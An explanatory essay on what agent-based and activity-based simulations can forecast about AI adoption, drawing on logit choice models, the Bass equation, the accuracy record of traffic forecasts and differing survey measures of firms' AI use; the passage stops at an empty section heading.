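# What agent-based simulation can and cannot forecast about the spread of AI

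## How agent-based and activity-based models produce a forecast

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many decision-makers, such as people or firms, follow rules, often influence one another, and together produce the overall result. To forecast how many firms will use artificial intelligence (AI) in three years, a modeller writes a rule for when a firm takes up an AI service, runs that rule for hundreds or thousands of simulated firms, and counts the users at the end. An activity-based model, a related method from transport planning, simulates each person's daily activities, such as work, school and shopping, and derives the person's trips from them. Planners then add up the trips to forecast the traffic on a road or the passengers on a train line.

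Forecasters of AI adoption have little history of their own to learn from. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that few studies offer a formal or quantitative model of how AI specifically spreads. Transport planners have worked with simulated travellers for long enough that some of their forecasts have reached their target dates. How much a forecaster of AI can learn from their experience depends on how similarly the two kinds of model work.

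### From zones to persons

Activity-based models grew out of dissatisfaction with the four-step model, which planners have used since the 1960s and still use. Mouw (2022), in *Comparison of an aggregated macroscopic trip-based 4-step model...*, describes the steps. First, the modeller divides a city into zones and estimates how many trips each zone produces and attracts, given its residents and jobs. The second step distributes the trips among destinations, commonly with a formula modelled on the law of gravity, in which zones with many jobs or shops draw more trips and zones that are far away or expensive to reach draw fewer. The third step splits the trips among means of transport, and the fourth assigns them to routes.

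A trip-based travel model works with zone totals at every step. It treats everyone in a zone as identical, or nearly so, and each trip as independent, so it can have a traveler leave by car and return by bus. An activity-based model starts instead from a synthetic population, a list of artificial people and households whose combined characteristics match census or survey totals, such as the number of households of each size and income.

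### One simulated person

*Activity-Based Travel Demand Models* (2014), a National Academies primer for planners, shows the completed daily schedule of one such person, a 55-year-old in household 626. The person leaves home by car at 7:00 with a passenger to drop off, then drives on alone to work at 7:10. The person runs a household errand at 15:25, shops at 16:10, and drives home at 17:00. At 19:00 the person goes shopping again, this time with someone else from the household, and leaves for home at 21:00.

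The program assembles such a day from a chain of choices, starting with long-term ones such as where the person works and how many cars the household owns. It then determines whether the person goes to work that day and how many tours the day contains (a tour is a chain of trips that starts and ends at the same place, usually home). Each tour needs a main destination, a departure and return time, a means of transport and perhaps some extra stops. In Atlanta's working model, which the Atlanta Regional Commission documents, the timing step alone offers 1,176 combinations of half-hours for leaving and returning, minus those that conflict with activities already scheduled. Early choices restrict later ones; for example, someone who walked to work has no car at lunchtime. Later choices also affect earlier ones, because a destination becomes more attractive when getting there is quick and cheap.

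A separate network model then assigns everyone's trips to routes and calculates how long each takes. If too many people drive to work at 7:10, the drive slows down, and the program runs the choices again with the slower times. Some people then leave earlier or take the train. Planners commonly repeat this process for a fixed number of rounds, between three and ten, and check that trips and travel times have more or less settled.

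Simulating the whole day matters most when a policy changes one part of it. The National Academies give the example of a commuter who responds to a road charge by dropping the shopping stop on the way home and going out again later in the evening. If that later trip still falls in the busy period, part of the congestion has moved to other roads. A model that treats trips separately cannot connect the dropped stop to the later trip.

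### The logit rule and the option constant

At most steps of the chain the program needs the probability of each option, and most activity-based models get it from a logit rule: a formula that turns the attractiveness of each option into the probability of choosing it. With two options, a bus of attractiveness B and a car of attractiveness C, the rule is

P(bus) = exp(B) / [exp(B) + exp(C)]

where exp is the exponential function. Attractiveness is a weighted sum of the things a traveller cares about. Suppose each minute of travel counts −0.05 and each dollar −0.3. A car trip of 30 minutes that costs 6 dollars scores −3.3, and a bus trip of 40 minutes for 2 dollars scores −2.6. The rule then gives the bus a probability of 67%.

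Now suppose a survey finds that only 20% of such travellers take the bus. The modeller gives the bus an option constant of −2.09, the number that makes the model reproduce the observed share. The modeller can then use the model to estimate the effect of a 3-dollar toll on the car.

| | Car | Bus | Probability of bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cost only | −3.30 | −2.60 | 67% |
| With the option constant for the bus | −3.30 | −4.69 | 20% |
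| With the constant and a 3-dollar toll on the car | −4.20 | −4.69 | 38% |

The constant makes the formula match the starting point but doesn't explain it. It stands for everything about buses that the formula leaves out, and the forecast of 38% assumes that all of this stays the same after the toll. In practice the constants can be large. *Congestion Pricing in a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Simoni, Kockelman and colleagues, 2018) simulates Austin, Texas, with a constant of −0.1 for the car and −1.5 for public transport. If these were the only two options and everything else were equal, that gap would put 80% of travellers in cars. The public transport constant covers the average fare, the wait and the walk to the stop, as well as local reluctance to use public transport.

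The plain logit rule also assumes that an improved bus service takes the same proportion of passengers from light rail as from cars, although bus and rail are closer substitutes. Modellers can relax this assumption by grouping similar options. Modellers of AI services face the same choice, because a new chatbot presumably takes more customers from other chatbots than from firms that use no AI.

The rule also shows why it is useful to simulate individuals. Suppose one traveller rates the bus 3 points more attractive than the car, and another rates the car 3 points more attractive than the bus. Their probabilities of taking the bus are 95% and 5%, an average of 50%. A toll that moves both by one point towards the bus raises the average to only 55%, because neither was close to switching. A model that merges them into one average traveller, indifferent between bus and car, would forecast a rise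 from 50% to 73%. The National Academies primer gives this kind of averaging as one reason why some zone-based models overstate the response to a new toll.

The program then uses a random draw to turn the probabilities into a choice. In the primer's example, a traveller has a probability of 0.56 of driving alone, 0.28 of sharing a car, and 0.16 for everything else. The program draws a number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.56 means driving alone, and one above that, up to 0.84, means sharing a car. The draw is 0.76, so this traveller shares a car.

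### One simulated firm

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an agent-based model of AI adoption with 300 simulated firms in 11 sectors. The simulation covers 300 days in 100 rounds. Four imaginary vendors sell AI services: one emphasises stability, one emphasises productivity, one specialises by sector and one is cheap.

At the start of a round, a firm with no AI contract sees three of the four vendors. The program picks one at random and the others with probabilities that depend on the vendor's marketing, its reputation and its fit with the firm's sector. The firm also receives news of how many others have adopted AI, what accidents they have had and which firms have failed. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, receives a summary of the firm's finances, contracts, past losses and surroundings, and returns a decision to stay without AI, adopt it, or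 adopt it and buy insurance against its failures. If the decision is to adopt, the firm negotiates a contract with the vendor. If the negotiation fails, the firm remains without one. If it signs, it is bound until the terms allow it to leave or switch.

The model then calculates the consequences for the firm. Yuan and colleagues had a real AI agent carry out office tasks, such as revising documents and clearing out files, in an isolated workspace. A checking program recorded the failures, and fixed rules converted them into monetary losses. The firm earns its ordinary profit plus any gain from AI, minus any losses, fees and premiums. The news that other firms receive in the next round includes its adoption and its accidents.

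By the end, 84.38% of firms used AI in the runs with insurance and 74.97% in the runs without. Neither figure is a forecast of adoption in a real economy. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The informative result is the gap between the two sets of runs, and it holds only if real managers react to losses and to news of their peers somewhat as the language model did.

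### Where the two kinds overlap and where they part

Some travel simulations are both agent-based and activity-based. The Austin study used MATSim, a program in which each agent has a plan for the day, carries it out on shared roads, scores the result and tries variations. Agents choose among plans using a logit rule, and the cycle repeats until they can no longer improve their scores by much. The agents affect one another because each car delays the cars behind it.

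Many activity-based models, however, contain no imitation. Members of a household may coordinate. In Atlanta's model, for example, a worker is more likely to stay at home if a pre-school child does. But nobody in these models takes the bus because the neighbours do. Adoption models usually depend on imitation. In *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026), a firm goes digital once digital firms make up a large enough share of the neighbours that outperform it.

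This difference affects whether errors in a forecast shrink or grow. A road becomes less attractive as more people choose it, so an overestimate of traffic partly corrects itself. When people imitate each other, an error can grow, because a modeller who sets early adoption slightly too high gives every later round more adopters to copy.

Rounds also represent different things in the two kinds of model. A travel model repeats its rounds to find a consistent picture of one typical day, so they don't represent the passage of time. *A Review of Activity-based Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* finds that most of the research examines individuals at a single point in time. In an adoption model, each round represents a period of time, and the forecast is the sequence of results from round to round.

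### The Bass equation

Not every forecast of adoption needs simulated firms. The usual point of comparison is the Bass model, a short equation that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give it as

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is the rate at which that share grows. The factor (1 − F) is the share who have not yet adopted. The coefficient p measures adoption that doesn't depend on what others do. The coefficient q measures imitation, and the equation multiplies it by F because people have more adopters to imitate as F grows. The adoption ceiling, m, is the share of the population that will ever adopt, so total adoption at any time is m times F.

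If p = 0.03 and q = 0.4 per year, values chosen only for illustration, adoption starts at 3% of the eventual adopters a year. Once half have adopted, the second bracket has risen to 0.23, so the remaining half adopt at a rate of 11.5% of the eventual total a year, or 6.9% of all firms if the ceiling is 60%. New adoption peaks after about six years and then declines because fewer firms are left to adopt. Total adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve.

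The equation converts easily into an agent-based rule. *Too Human to Model* (2025) describes the version in which an agent adopts if one random number falls below p, or if another falls below q times the share of its neighbours who have adopted. The plain equation treats the whole population as well mixed, but in the agent-based version firms can differ in which neighbours they watch, in size and in caution.

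The available data may not support the added detail. Wang, Yi and Harting (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Diffusion of AI*, fitted an extended Bass model to surveys of AI adoption in 45 countries. They found that use by individuals spurred adoption by organisations, but they detected no imitation within either group in their two-year panel. Firms may still imitate each other, since two years is a short record, but a modeller who needs a strength for that imitation must for now get it largely from other sources.

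### Why one run is not enough

Because the program settles choices by random draws, two runs with the same inputs give different results. The size of the difference depends on how many agents make the choice. If each of 1,000 firms independently has an 18% chance of adopting, about two runs in three will end within 1.2 percentage points of 18%. For a sector with 20 firms, the range is nearly 9 points either way. Similarly, regional totals in travel models vary little from run to run, but modellers may need to average the count on a minor road or a little-used bus route over many runs.

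Modellers can also fix the random seed, the starting number that determines the whole sequence of draws. Any difference between runs then comes from the inputs, which makes comparisons cleaner, but each run still shows only one possible outcome.

Imitation makes the problem worse, since a few lucky early adoptions may set off a wave of adoption in one run but not in another. Suppose half the runs end near 90% adoption and half near 5%. The average, about 47%, is far from the result of every run. Almirall and colleagues therefore ran their most important settings up to 1,000 times and reported the share of runs in which adoption took off. Yuan and colleagues used three random seeds, running each with and without insurance. Using the same seeds for both cases removes some of the noise from the comparison, but three pairs show little about how widely the results vary.

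Repeated runs of a model show how much its results vary by chance under one set of rules and inputs. If the adoption rule is wrong, a thousand runs will make the forecast very precise, but it will still be wrong.

### Calibration, validation and conditional forecasts

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches observed data. Choosing −2.09 to make the bus share 20% was calibration. Validation means comparing the output with data that the modeller did not use for calibration. People often confuse the two, and a model that matches last year's figures can look validated when it was only calibrated to them. According to a paper in the National Academies' volume *Innovations in Travel Demand Modeling*, modellers can adjust any model until it reproduces its base year, and a better guide to a model's quality is how it responds to changed conditions, such as new prices.

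A backcast is one way to observe such a response without waiting for the future. The modeller runs the model for a past year, with that year's population, jobs and roads as inputs, and compares the result with surveys from that time. Mouw did this for the Dutch city of Almere, going back from 2017 to 2010 with a four-step model and a more detailed simulation of individual travellers. The backcast was not wholly independent of the calibration, because the developers of both models had originally estimated them on surveys pooled from 2010 to 2017, and Mouw re-estimated only selected parameters for 2017. Mouw also cites a recommended gap of at least ten years between the two dates, to give behaviour time to change.

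Any test of a forecast has to account for whether the forecast was conditional or unconditional. A conditional forecast states what will happen if inputs, such as a price, take given values, as in "With a 3-dollar toll, 38% will take the bus." New York's activity-based model, which generates 28.8 million journeys for an average weekday, took seven sets of toll rates as inputs before the city had settled on a charge (MTA, *Central Business District (CBD) Tolling Program Environmental Assessment*, 2022). An unconditional forecast states what will happen without assuming values for the inputs, so it requires a forecast of the inputs as well.

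The distinction helps identify why a forecast was wrong. If the city charges 2 dollars instead of 3, the analyst can rerun the model with 2 dollars and check whether the behavioural part was right. Published figures for AI adoption tend to look unconditional because they come with a date. For example, Wang and colleagues simulate adoption by 50% of organisations by 2029, but under a benchmark calibration and assumptions about how quickly barriers to adoption fall. A fair test would check those assumptions separately from the date.

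### Travel choices and AI adoption compared

The transport record can inform forecasts of AI only if the two problems share some structure. In both, individuals choose among a few options, and price affects the choice. A toll and a subscription fee can enter a logit rule in the same way. Both fields also have to forecast options that do not exist yet, such as a new rail line or a new AI service. These options have no observed share from which to calibrate the option constant, so the modeller must borrow or guess it.

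The differences mostly favour the travel forecaster. People commute by much the same means year after year, and planners have surveyed them for decades. Atlanta's model combines parts estimated on a 2001 household survey with parts estimated on a 2011 one, which is defensible only if habits change slowly. In Almere, travel habits changed so little between 2010 and 2017 that Mouw could not properly test how the models respond to change. AI services change in price and ability within months, so last year's survey may describe a product that is no longer sold.

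Travellers also know their options fairly well, as the logit rule in its usual form assumes, but firms facing AI often do not. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use of ChatGPT, concludes that firms are still learning where the technology belongs in their work, and that adoption is only the start of deployment. A traveller makes a single choice between car and bus, but a firm can buy from two vendors at once or use AI in only one department. In the Census survey, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions.

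The failures of travel forecasting are therefore stronger evidence about AI forecasts than its successes are. Travel modelers had stable habits and good surveys to work from, so where their forecasts still failed, a forecaster of AI has little reason to expect better. Their successes carry over only to the extent that the AI forecast depends on the same kind of choice. The spread of AI also depends on firms imitating one another, which most travel models have never had to predict.

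## How far travel forecasts have missed

A good first step in judging a forecast is to check how far similar forecasts have missed. This requires no knowledge of how the model works, and it captures errors the modeller never thought of. For roads, the largest such record is the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), which compares forecasts with later traffic counts for 1,291 projects.

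### How the researchers built the record

The researchers gathered forecasts from six American states and from Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Their full database holds 2,611 projects, but many had not yet opened or had no usable count. For the rest, they took the first count after opening and compared it with the forecast, adjusted to the same year. They expressed each error as a percentage of the forecast:

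percent difference = 100 × (count − forecast) / forecast

If the forecast for a road is 20,000 vehicles a day and the count is 15,000, the difference is −25%. A negative number means the forecast was too high.

Comparing forecasts with traffic counts took some judgement. Agencies often had no record of when a project opened, so the researchers allowed one extra year for resurfacing and two for larger works before they accepted a count. They also inspected 399 road segments where the count and the forecast differed by more than 75%, and attributed all but 18 to faulty data. In one case, the data paired a forecast of 10,780 vehicles for a motorway ramp with a count of 129,013. Removing such cases is reasonable, but it means the most extreme errors in the record depend partly on the researchers' decisions.

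The sample is not random either. About 90% of the projects opened in 2003 or later, and almost half of the forecasts were for repaving. A repaved road carries much the same traffic as before, so including these projects should make forecasts look more accurate than they usually are. Forecasts for the 28 new roads in the sample nevertheless missed by less than those for existing roads, 10.6% on average against 16.3%, but 28 roads are too few to show whether new roads are generally easier to forecast.

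### The size of the errors

Traffic came in 5.6% below forecast on average, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that figure. The average miss, whether above or below forecast, was 17.3%. The middle 90% of projects ranged from 37.6% below forecast to 36.9% above it.

Percentage errors were larger for projects with less forecast traffic. Forecasts of up to 3,000 vehicles a day missed by 24.6% on average, while forecasts of more than 60,000 missed by 10.2%. Forecasts of AI adoption should likewise be less accurate for a small sector than for a whole economy, even when averaged over many simulation runs.

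Whether an error of 17% matters depends on the decision. Roads are built in whole lanes, and the National Academies found that about 95% of the forecasts were accurate enough to give the right number of lanes. Around 1% of road segments needed another lane, and 4% could have been built with fewer.

### Errors that come from the inputs

Forecasts missed by 12.9% on average when the count came one year later, and by 16.8% when it came five years later. Beyond five years the average miss was 29.6%, and the middle 90% of projects ranged from 45% below forecast to 72% above. Time alone may not explain this increase, because the older projects in the sample tended to be major construction works. Forecasts for the same year they were made missed by 20.1%, more than those for one or five years later, and the researchers could not say why.

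A travel model takes as given much of what changes over the years, including the region's population, its employment and the price of fuel. The National Academies estimate that each additional percentage point of unemployment in the year a road opens lowers traffic by 3%. By that estimate, if two roads have the same forecast but one opens when unemployment is 4.5% and the other when it is 9.5%, the second will carry about 15% less traffic. Forecasters seem to have assumed that the economy would stay as it was when they made their forecasts.

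The recession that began in 2008 accounts for the average overestimate. When the researchers adjusted the counts to remove the effect of the rise in unemployment, the average difference went from −5.6% to +1.3%, but the spread of the errors did not shrink. A forecaster who had foreseen the recession would have been nearly right on average but still far off on many individual roads.

Population growth caused a similar problem. In counties that grew by more than 1%, traffic fell 12.8% short of the forecast on average, compared with 8.6% in counties with a stable population. Forecasts for growing places depend more on expected newcomers, some of whom never arrive.

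The researchers also studied six projects in detail, and for five they could estimate what the forecast would have been with correct values for inputs such as jobs, population and fuel prices.

| Project | Traffic compared with forecast | After correcting the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Eastown Road extension, Ohio | −43% | −28% |
| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60% | −56% |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston | −16% | −10% |
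| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27% | −8% |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5% | −6% |

In these figures, which come from the National Academies' own summary, correcting the inputs removed more than half of the error only at Cynthiana, and at US-41 the error grew slightly. The National Academies nevertheless conclude that correct inputs removed most of the error in four of the five cases. Their text gives a remaining error of 3% for Eastown Road, much smaller than the figure in the summary. At Cynthiana, the main source of error was the forecast of traffic entering from outside the area, which turned out to be 43% lower than expected. Nobody could explain why so few vehicles used the Indian Street Bridge.

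A better model does not correct errors in its inputs. Suppose planners expect 100,000 new residents and only 60,000 arrive. A four-step model and an activity-based model will both forecast too much traffic, because both will include trips by the 40,000 people who never came. A simulation of AI adoption would also carry an input error into its forecast if it gave every firm a price that turned out to be wrong.

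### Toll roads and railways

Forecasts for toll roads and railways have missed by more, and most were too high. The National Academies cite two findings on toll roads. Bain found that traffic on about 100 of them was 23% below forecast on average, and Li and Hensher found a 45% shortfall on 14 Australian toll roads in their first year. For railways, *How (in)accurate are demand forecasts in public works projects*, which covers 210 transport projects in 14 countries, reports that nine out of ten passenger forecasts were too high. The average overestimate was 106% of the actual number of passengers, so the railways carried about half as many passengers as forecast.

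One explanation is that planners who believe in a project are too optimistic about it. Another is that promoters deliberately overstate forecasts to win funding, which is easy to do with a model that has many adjustable assumptions.

Choosing projects by their forecasts can create the same pattern even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose ten proposed railway lines would each carry 10,000 passengers a day, and the forecasts range randomly from 7,000 to 13,000. If the government funds only the lines with forecasts above 11,000, every line it builds will carry fewer passengers than forecast.

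Optimism alone may not explain the record. Traffic on the sample's 45 road projects from 1981 to 1990 was on average 28% above forecast. Optimists should have overestimated traffic, unless optimism about a free road means expecting less congestion on it. Tolls do not always lead to overestimates either. Odeck and Welde, whom the National Academies also cite, studied 68 Norwegian toll roads and found that forecasts were about 4% too low.

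Misstatement and selection would both lead to overestimates where funding depends on the forecast, so it is hard to tell from records of completed projects which one was responsible. An independent forecaster may prevent misstatement, but correcting for selection requires lowering the forecast of whichever project wins funding. Both are a concern for AI forecasts, because companies that sell AI services gain from forecasts of high demand, and striking forecasts attract more attention.

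Some failures have several causes. The South Bay Expressway, a private toll road in San Diego, opened in November 2007, just before the recession and while traffic across the nearby Mexican border was falling. When traffic on the road was low, the operator raised the tolls, which drove more drivers away, and it went bankrupt in 2010. A conditional forecast based on the original toll would no longer have applied, because the operator changed the toll in response to the demand that the forecast was meant to predict.

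### Which methods produced these forecasts

None of these figures measures the accuracy of activity-based models. The database records no forecasting method for 676 of its 1,291 projects, or 52%. Of the other forecasts, 252 extended the trend in past traffic counts, 179 came from regional four-step models, 177 used professional judgement to combine trends and model results, and seven relied on population growth.

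Forecasts from regional models missed by 16.9% on average, and forecasts based on trends missed by 22.2%. This is some evidence that modelling the causes of traffic helps, but the methods were applied to different projects, and the mix of projects can evidently matter as much as the method. Forecasts with no recorded method missed by only 15.5%, probably because most of them came from one agency with many routine projects.

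The average miss fell from 34.8% for forecasts made between 1981 and 1990 to 11.8% for those made after 2010. This drop may reflect shorter forecasting periods rather than better models. A forecast made after 2010 could enter the sample only if its project had opened by 2017, so all of these forecasts were for only a few years ahead.

The National Academies therefore suggest that the best way to compare types of model is to have them forecast the same projects.

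### The comparison in Columbus

*A Comparison of the Four-Step Versus Tour-Based Models*, by Ferdous, Bhat and colleagues, tested the two kinds of model against each other in Columbus, Ohio. The regional planning agency used a tour-based model, an early form of activity-based model. The state's transport department had developed a four-step model from the same data.

The researchers ran both models for 1990, 2000 and 2005 and looked closely at three projects. Polaris gained a new motorway interchange and parkway as its shops and jobs grew rapidly. At Spring-Sandusky, the state rebuilt and widened several motorways between 1993 and 2003. Hilliard-Rome developed rapidly without major road works. A fourth area, where little had changed, served as a control. Both models used census-based population data and identical road networks. As in the Almere backcast, this largely removed the input errors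 that make real forecasts less accurate.

| Average error (four-step / tour-based) | 1990 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household car ownership | 16.6% / 15.8% | 16.5% / 16.1% | 14.8% / 19.4% |
| Commuting within and out of each county | 15.6% / 13.4% | 8.3% / 8.6% | 11.8% / 9.4% |
| Average commuting time | 35.1% / 16.8% | 24.4% / 20.5% | 14.2% / 11.4% |
| Traffic on individual roads | 31.3% / 34.0% | 20.0% / 20.1% | 26.1% / 26.9% |

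Ferdous and colleagues judge the tour-based model slightly better than the four-step model for the region as a whole. Its advantage is clearest for commuting times, and it also came closer on how many people left for work in busy periods. But for 2005 it did worse on car ownership. It beat the four-step model on car ownership mainly in Franklin County, which contains Columbus and about 80% of the region's households, and did worse in nearly all the other counties.

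The advantage disappeared on individual roads. The tour-based model came slightly closer around Hilliard-Rome in all three years, while the four-step model did so around Spring-Sandusky and in the control area. At Polaris, the tour-based model was clearly better for 1990, but the two were about equal after that.

One likely reason is that the program grouped trips into four broad periods of the day before the last step, assigning them to routes, and so lost much of the detail in the tour-based model's departure times. The choice of projects may also have mattered. All three involved new roads or new development, whereas a model of whole days should help most when a policy such as a toll changes when and how people travel. Ferdous and colleagues also compared levels of traffic in each year. They lacked the data to compare the changes from before a project to after it, which a planner needs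 to know when deciding whether to build a road.

This was one early tour-based model in one city, so the result may not hold for other models of its kind. But it shows that a model can predict commuting better without predicting traffic on a given road any better. Even with good inputs, both models' forecasts for individual roads were off by 20% or more. A simulation of AI adoption might similarly be right about which kinds of firm adopt and still predict the total no better than a simple equation, so the modeller has to test the particular output that people will use.

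### From a single number to a range

Past errors can turn a point forecast, which gives a single number, into a range. Suppose a planner forecasts 30,000 vehicles a day for a project similar to the 1,291 in the record. Applying the 5th and 95th percentiles of the past errors gives

lower end: 30,000 × (1 − 0.376) = 18,720

upper end: 30,000 × (1 + 0.369) = 41,070

The planner can then say that nine out of ten such projects would carry between about 19,000 and 41,000 vehicles. Traffic on the median project was 7.5% below its forecast, so the best single guess is about 27,750.

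This calculation treats all projects alike. The researchers also used quantile regression, which fits a line with a chosen share of past outcomes below it. For a single road segment with a forecast of F vehicles, their 5th percentile is −827 + 0.62F and their 95th is 2,940 + 1.42F. A forecast of 30,000 becomes a range of about 17,800 to 45,500, which is wider because single segments vary more than whole projects. *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2021) takes each project's details into account. If a travel model forecasts 30,000 vehicles on an existing main road five years ahead, and unemployment is 4% when the forecast is made, the range is 19,000 to 36,000.

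The National Academies advise planners to check whether they would make the same decision at both ends of the range. If they would, the uncertainty matters little. If a road needs widening at 36,000 vehicles but not at 19,000, planners should study the project further or consider a less risky one.

Modellers can also produce a range by rerunning the model with high and low values for its inputs. This shows which inputs matter most, but modellers have to guess how far each input might be from its assumed value, and the range leaves out errors with other causes, such as the unexplained shortfall at the Indian Street Bridge. A range built from past errors includes the unexplained ones, but it assumes that the future will resemble the period in which those errors occurred.

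AI adoption has no such table of errors yet. Making one would require many forecasts whose target dates have passed, and few quantitative forecasts of AI adoption exist. It would also require comparable measurements, and surveys of AI use don't all count the same thing. The forecasts would also have to concern different outcomes. The road projects went through the same recession, but each also had its own location and its own surprises. Twenty forecasts of AI use among American firms in 2027 would all share one outcome, so they would be weak evidence of how far such forecasts typically miss. Separate forecasts for many countries and sectors would help, although a sudden fall in the price of AI services could make them all miss in the same direction.

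A forecaster also cannot apply the percentages for roads directly to AI adoption. They would give a range of 25% to 55% for a forecast that 40% of firms will use AI, but for a forecast of 80% the upper end would be 110%, which is impossible. Anyone who claims a much narrower range for AI adoption several years ahead should still explain why adoption is easier to predict than traffic, especially since almost half of the road forecasts were for roads that were only being repaved.

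Before anyone can make a table for AI, someone will have to keep the forecasts. The National Academies recommend that agencies record the basic details of every forecast when they make it and, for unusual projects, archive the model and its inputs so that others can rerun it. Their researchers obtained three archived models and were able to run all of them, even though some of the forecasts were at least 15 years old. For a simulation of AI adoption, the archive would need the code, the random seeds and the assumed prices. If a language model makes the firms' decisions, as in the simulation by Yuan and colleagues, the archive would also need a copy of that exact model.

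## What counts as adopting AI, and how past adoption forecasts fared

AI adoption has no obvious measure to check a forecast against, unlike traffic, where vehicles can be counted. In the latest figures from 2026, the share of businesses using AI is about 25% according to the US Census Bureau, 56% according to the payments company Ramp and almost 90% according to the consultancy McKinsey. A forecaster has to choose one of these measures before writing any rule for simulated firms, because the model's definition of adoption must match the one used to check the forecast.

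### Who answers and what counts

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million firms. Every two weeks the Bureau asks about 200,000 of them whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. When every firm counts equally, 18% used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also weights the answers by employment, so that a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten, and arrives at 32%. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

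At about the same time, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The share ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The American figure weights firms by employment, so the comparable Census figure is 32%, not 18%.

The mix of firms and the unit of analysis seem to explain less of the difference between the surveys than Allen thinks. Allen says they probably account for most of it, but weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the Census share was 50% to 60%. Much of the gap probably comes from who answers the surveys. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report using AI, while some Census respondents may count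 only substantial uses. About one Census respondent in ten did not know. Participation may matter too, as only about 10% of firms responded to the Census survey in this period, according to the National Academies, and nobody knows how much AI the other 90% used.

Allen's comparison also includes a survey of workers, which found that 41% of the American workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025. This share should be lower than the executives' figure even if everyone answers accurately, because the executives' figure is weighted by employment and so counts all of a firm's employees once the firm uses any AI.

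Surveys of European firms show a similar gap. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, surveys firms with at least ten employees and counts a firm as a user if it uses any technology on a list. The list had seven types of AI until Eurostat added an eighth in 2025 (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By this measure, 8.1% of firms used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025 (The Sofia Globe, *Eurostat*, 2025). *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found that about 70% of firms in 12 euro area countries used AI in December 2025. A likely reason for the gap is that this survey let firms report anything from experiments to significant use, and only 7% described their use as significant. Firm size can't explain it, because even the smallest firms in the survey, which Eurostat leaves out, reported 60%,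 three times Eurostat's average.

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses, and it counts a customer as an adopter in any month when the customer pays for an AI product. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts the share of adopters among Ramp's customers at 55.9% for September 2026. Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but they miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of businesses, a qualification that others can easily omit when they repeat the figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), for example, says the payment series shows that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September.

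In McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, a figure Benaich also reports. More than a third of the respondents work for organisations with revenue above 1 billion dollars, so the figure is weak evidence about the typical firm.

| Measure | Unit and weighting | What counts as adoption | Date | Share |
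|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | US firms, each equal | Use in any business function in the last two weeks | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% |
| Census survey | US firms, by employment | The same | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Current use, as an executive reports it | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 69% |
| Worker survey in Allen | US workers | Own use of generative AI at work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
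| Eurostat | EU firms with ten or more employees | Use of at least one listed technology | 2025 | 20% |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Euro area firms | Any use, including experiments | Dec 2025 | About 70% |
| Ramp | Ramp's US customers | A payment for AI during the month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey | Respondents worldwide, by their country's GDP | Regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

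### The Census series and its changes of wording

The definition of adoption can change even within a single survey. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) recounts that the Census series rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. Until then, the Bureau had asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. A modeller who joined the two parts of the series would see adoption nearly double within weeks, and might then calibrate the model to include a strong imitation effect when only the question had changed.

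Ramp had campaigned for such a change. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old question was too narrow, and the jump suggests that it was. But most of the gap remained under the new wording. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) puts the official estimate for March 2026 at 18.9% and Ramp's own at 50.4%.

The share of users has risen since the change, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 19.8% in mid-April 2026 and 24.6% in early October. It rose steadily until April, by about half a percentage point a month, and then by nearly 0.9 points a month. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every result, dated by the end of the two weeks that firms reported on.

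In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again. Because of an executive order, it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets and a longer list of examples (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have changed the overall share much. Its effect on a single sector is harder to judge. In health care and social assistance the share fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but it had also dropped three points in early February, when the wording had not changed, and recovered two weeks later.

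### Depth and abandonment

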